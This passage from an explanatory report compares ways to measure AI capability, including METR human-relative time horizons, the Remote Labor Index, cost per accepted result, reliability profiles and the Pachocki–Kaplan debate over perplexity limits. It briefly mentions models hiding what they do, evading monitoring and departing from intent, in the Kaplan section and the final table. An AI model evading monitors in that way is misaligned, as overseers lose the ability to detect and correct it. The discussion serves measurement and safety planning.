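### The length at which people become more reliable

A 50% horizon holds an AI to a pass mark that people may not reach either. METR's human testers often failed, and a curve fitted to their results puts their own 50% horizon at 98 minutes. A forum post, *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, proposes comparing the two directly. Its human-relative horizon is the longest task on which an AI is still more reliable than people, which is the point where the two success curves cross:

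log₂ of the crossing length = (b × log₂ h − b′ × log₂ h′) / (b − b′)

h and b are the AI's 50% horizon and the steepness of its curve, and h′ and b′ are the same quantities for people. GPT-5 had a horizon of 137 minutes and a steepness of about 0.57, compared with 98 minutes and 0.38 for people. With these values, the formula shows that the curves cross at about four and a half hours. GPT-5 was more reliable than METR's testers on tasks shorter than that and less reliable on longer ones, because people's success rate falls more slowly as tasks get longer.

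This removes the arbitrary choice between 50% and 80%, and it answers a question that many readers wrongly think the ordinary horizon answers, namely when AI will match people. But the results depend enormously on how well the people did. METR has played down its data on human success rates because the testers had little incentive to finish the longest tasks. The post therefore repeats the calculation for better-motivated people who complete 50% of 16-hour tasks, where the fitted curve for METR's testers gives 22%:

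| | Crossing with METR's testers | Crossing with better-motivated people |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 7 hours 20 minutes | 39 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 444 billion minutes | 36 minutes |

At 2,000 hours a year, 444 billion minutes is 3.7 million years of work. The number is so large because the calculation divides by the difference in steepness between Opus 4.5 (0.40) and people (0.38), which is only about 0.02. The post warns against taking the number literally. Under the stronger assumption about people, Opus 4.5 falls slightly behind the OpenAI model.

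The same problem undermines the trend. The post finds that the human-relative horizon had been doubling every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period. It also projects from a fitted curve that AI would overtake METR's testers at every task length by September 2026, or by April 2027 if people could complete 80% of 16-hour tasks. These forecasts extend the human curve far beyond the longest task anyone attempted, to lengths at which both people and AI would fail almost every time.

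Comparing success rates at one task length is much safer than looking for the length at which the human and AI curves cross. On 16-hour tasks, the fitted curves give success rates of about 33% for Opus 4.5 and 22% for METR's testers. If better-motivated people would reach 50%, the AI is behind, but the gap changes by only 28 percentage points, whereas the crossing could move by a factor of billions. A company could make this comparison itself by giving the same 30 tasks to its staff and to an agent, and having someone judge the results without knowing who produced them.

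### Whole projects that a client would accept

The Remote Labor Index uses commercial work instead of tasks written for a test. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI released it in October 2025. Its 240 projects, which freelancers had already completed for pay, include 3D product models, architectural plans, animated videos, small games and data analysis. The projects had taken the freelancers a median of 11.5 hours and an average of about 29.

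An agent gets the client's brief and files, and has to deliver everything the client asked for. People then compare the result with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The main score, the automation rate, is the share of attempted projects judged acceptable.

At the launch, the best agent, Manus, achieved 2.5%, or 6 of 240 projects, and GPT-5 achieved 1.7%. In the same period, GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of over two hours, and in GDPval experts rated its work at least as good as a human expert's on about 39% of tasks. These results are compatible because freelance projects are longer, many depend on how something looks or moves, and a client may reject a whole delivery over one corrupt file. But someone who had seen only the 39% figure would have badly overestimated how close GPT-5 was to replacing a freelancer.

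The launch scores are too old to describe the agents of late 2026, whose time horizons are many times longer. The scores were also imprecise. Manus succeeded in six of 240 attempts, so its true success rate could plausibly have been anywhere from 1% to 5%.

An all-or-nothing score hides partial help. If an agent's draft of an animation needs two hours of repair and would have taken 12 hours to make from scratch, the designer has saved ten hours, yet the project counts as a failure. The index therefore suits questions about whether an agent can replace a person on a whole job, but it will understate how useful an agent is to somebody who works alongside it. Much of the work in the index is also visual, so a low score is weak evidence about how an agent would perform in an accounts department.

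### Human hours and money per accepted result

A company choosing between two tools can use a simpler figure, the number of hours people spend for each result that passes a check. This counts all the time spent instructing the system, supervising it and checking its work, including time spent on results that fail.

Suppose two systems attempt the same 100 four-hour tasks. System A is the agent from the team that reported saving 400 hours. Staff accept 80 of its results and spend 150 hours instructing it and checking its work. They accept only 70 of system B's results but spend 60 hours instructing and checking it, perhaps because it asks its questions at the start and marks the passages it is unsure about.

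| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Results accepted | 80 | 70 |
| Gross hours saved | 320 | 280 |
| Human hours spent | 150 | 60 |
| Net hours saved | 170 | 220 |
| Human hours per accepted result | 1.88 | 0.86 |

System A leads on gross hours and would also look better by its success rate on a benchmark. But it takes more than twice as much human time per accepted result, and the team is 50 hours better off with B. Redoing the failures by hand doesn't change this, since the 20 or 30 remaining tasks would have taken four hours each anyway.

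Unlike any count of hours saved, the ratio can be calculated without guessing how long the work would have taken without the system, because people can log the hours they spend with it. If the tasks would really have taken 2.7 hours each, gross hours fall by a third for both systems, but the ratios stay at 1.88 and 0.86.

A system with a higher ratio can still be the better choice if the tasks take long enough by hand. System A's ten extra results took 90 extra human hours, or nine hours each, which is too many when staff could do each task by hand in four. If the tasks took 12 hours by hand, A would save 810 hours and B 780, so A would be better. The ratio also doesn't account for volume. A system that produced five acceptable results for one hour of human time would have a ratio of 0.2 but leave 95 tasks undone.

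Skipping checks improves this figure, just as it raises the recorded saving. If each undetected bad result does 20 hours of damage, three more from B than from A would cancel B's lead of 50 hours. The same people should judge both systems against the same standard, ideally without knowing which system did the work. If acceptance rates matter to the choice, they should also try more than 100 tasks, because a gap of 10 percentage points could be due to chance with only 100 attempts per system.

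Human hours leave out what the AI itself costs. Cost per accepted result adds it:

cost per accepted result = (human hours × hourly wage + AI charges + losses from errors) / results accepted

Suppose an hour of staff time costs $60, system A charges $2 per task and system B charges $50. Leaving losses aside, A costs $9,200 for 80 results, or $115 each, and B costs $8,600 for 70, or $123 each. B still saves more human time, but A is now slightly cheaper per result. Their costs per result are equal when B charges about $44 per task. Both cost far less than doing a task by hand, which costs $240.

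A price of $50 for four hours of work is plausible, since the median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 worth of computing a day in August. Prices change quickly, so a company should record human hours and AI charges separately and recalculate the cost when prices change. It should estimate the losses from errors more carefully than the prices, because a month with few errors may not include the worst kind.

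Neither figure shows whether the accepted results were worth having, which is what value uplift measures.

### Scoring reliability in four parts

A single success rate leaves out much of what people need to know before letting an agent work unsupervised. In 2026 a research group at Princeton University proposed replacing it with twelve measures of consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. The group tested 14 models and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability.

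An agent is consistent if it does the same thing each time it gets the same task. Suppose two agents both succeed on 80% of attempts at a set of 100 tasks. The first always completes the same 80 tasks, while the second has an 80% chance of completing each one. If both attempt the whole set five times, the first will complete 80 tasks all five times, and the second only about 33. A team could stop giving the first agent the tasks it fails, but it could never safely stop checking the second, which might fail any of them.

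Testers measure robustness by changing something that should not matter, such as the wording of the request, the layout of a file or whether a tool briefly stops responding, and recording how far the success rate falls. If an agent drops from 80% to 50% when a colleague phrases the request differently, the original score overstates how well it will work for most of the office.

Predictability is how well an agent's confidence indicates which of its results are wrong. Suppose system A marks 25 of its 100 results as doubtful, including 18 of its 20 failures. Staff could check only those 25, which would take 25 hours instead of 100, and miss two failures among the other 75. If the agent had the same 80% success rate but were equally confident about everything, checking 25 results at random would catch about five failures and miss 15.

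Safety covers how often the agent breaks a rule it was given and how bad the consequences are, so it is the part of the profile closest to expected loss. It needs its own score because an average would hide a rare disaster.

A profile doesn't rank agents by itself. One agent may be more consistent and another more cautious, so the buyer has to decide which matters more. Averaging the four scores would hide the differences that the profile was meant to show. A more sensible approach is to set a minimum for each score, with a much stricter one for safety where the agent can delete, send or pay for things. A profile is also more expensive to produce, because testers have to run each task several times and in several versions. The results apply only to the kind of work tested, so an agent that copes well with a rephrased web search may not cope with a rephrased contract.

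### Predicting text as the basis for a limit

The newest proposal is for limiting AI development, not for managing an office. On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that AI companies should compare their models by perplexity and use it to set shared safety standards. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. For each piece of a text, the model gives a probability to every possible next piece. Testers look only at the probability it gave to the piece that really came next, and calculate:

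log-perplexity = −(average of the natural logarithms of those probabilities)

If the model gave the right continuations probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its log-perplexity is 1.39, and its perplexity is e to that power, which is 4. A perplexity of 4 means the model's average uncertainty equals that of a choice between four equally likely options, so lower values are better.

Pachocki argues for perplexity on the grounds that modern AI gets most of its intelligence from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict an enormous amount of text, and that later methods mostly use what the model has already learned. Perplexity also requires no human baseline, panel of judges or supply of ever harder tasks, and it has no ceiling at 100%.

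*OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI published its own scores for the first time, and that they fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8 for the newest models. Pachocki proposed that companies agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until they understand their models better and have better tools for monitoring them. Pachocki did not say where the first limit should be. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman also called for agreed limits on November 30, with safeguards in place before each step up.

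*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to the published scores and finds that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. The scores cover 13 models, tested on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code that the models had not trained on. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports Ord's concern that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits the sample is small.

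Nobody knows what a given score will mean in practice. According to *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report on the essay, models began to solve long-open mathematical problems at about 0.76, and Pachocki expects new abilities between 0.68 and 0.70 that people don't yet have tests for. Getting from 0.76 to that range would take five or six months at the recent pace, or around three years at the old one. Pachocki also concedes that no one knows the lowest score a model could reach on real text, and that small improvements near that floor might bring very large gains in intelligence. A limit of 0.70 could therefore be far too cautious or take effect far too late.

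### Kaplan's reply

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's own curve, called pretraining loss (here another name for log-perplexity) an excellent research tool, and offered to work on shared measures. But Kaplan sees three drawbacks to using loss as a limit, which 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) describes.

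The most important is that perplexity leaves out whatever a model gains from reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. Anthropic scored several OpenAI models on a combined index of capability:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About the same as o1 and o3 | 127 |
| o1 | About the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | About the same as GPT-4o | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |

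A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was the more capable model. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, also highlights the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3. If Anthropic's points are equivalent to Epoch AI's, the gap represents about 16 months of progress at the usual rate, yet perplexity barely changed. OpenAI's own chart supports this objection to limiting loss. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores on it, though they were released almost three years apart. GPT-4 had a time horizon of about four minutes, while GPT-5, released between the two, had a time horizon of more than two hours.

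Kaplan also objects that companies could easily game the measure by changing how they train a model so that its loss gets worse without making the model weaker. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z, which has infinite perplexity but could be arbitrarily capable. Auditors would catch that, but subtler versions would be harder to spot. Even when companies are honest, their models are difficult to compare because, as Mowshowitz notes, the scores depend on how each model family divides text into pieces and on its training data.

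Limiting only pretraining would push companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that depart from what people intend. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and says there is evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

Kaplan works for a competitor of OpenAI, but independent data also support the main objection. Ivanov predicted the ECI scores of 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026, from each model's release date and its perplexity before later training. At a fixed perplexity, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year. The best models of this kind were improving by 13.3 points a year, so 52% of the progress would have continued under a cap on perplexity, with a 95% interval from 35% to 75%. Measuring perplexity on web pages instead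 of code made little difference. If the result holds for the leading companies, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a cap could at most halve the pace of progress. Companies under a cap would also have more reason to work on everything the cap doesn't cover.

That would make perplexity a poor limit by itself, but Pachocki asked for "other measurements" alongside it, so the two scientists disagree less than their exchange might suggest. Kaplan would also track the finished model's capabilities, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing related figures on how much of the research AI does, how well people oversee agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Perplexity has the advantage that developers can measure it as soon as pretraining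 ends, before later training gives the model most of its practical skills, so they could treat a sudden drop as a reason to start testing earlier.

### Matching the measure to the decision

A second measure is most useful when it errs for different reasons than the first. The ECI and the task-length horizon are a poor pair because they both miss the same thing and would probably mislead in the same direction. An index of whole projects pairs better with either one, because people judge the finished work.

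Someone buying a tool can test it on the work it is meant for, so they should use published scores only to draw up a shortlist. When deciding how much autonomy to give an agent, its average performance matters less than the worst plausible outcome. An agent that only drafts internal notes can therefore work alone with weaker test results than one that can delete customer records.

A safety threshold should be based on direct tests of the dangerous ability, because neither perplexity nor the ECI shows which abilities a model has. It should also be based on tests of how well monitoring works on the model, since the same ability is more dangerous in a model that can hide what it is doing.

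The pairings in this table are the report's own judgment, and no study has tested them.

| Decision | Main measure | Companion measure | What the companion can catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying a tool | Human hours per accepted result, on the buyer's own tasks | Cost per accepted result, including losses from errors | A system that saves staff time but costs too much to run or repair |
| Forecasting progress | Trend in the Epoch Capabilities Index | Share of whole projects that clients would accept | Progress on tests that doesn't carry over to finished work |
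| Granting autonomy | Reliability profile, with a minimum for each part | Expected loss, given what the agent can access | A rare error that would cost more than all the time saved |
| Setting a safety threshold | Success at the specific dangerous task, with many attempts | How often monitors catch the model when it misbehaves | A model that can hide what it is doing |
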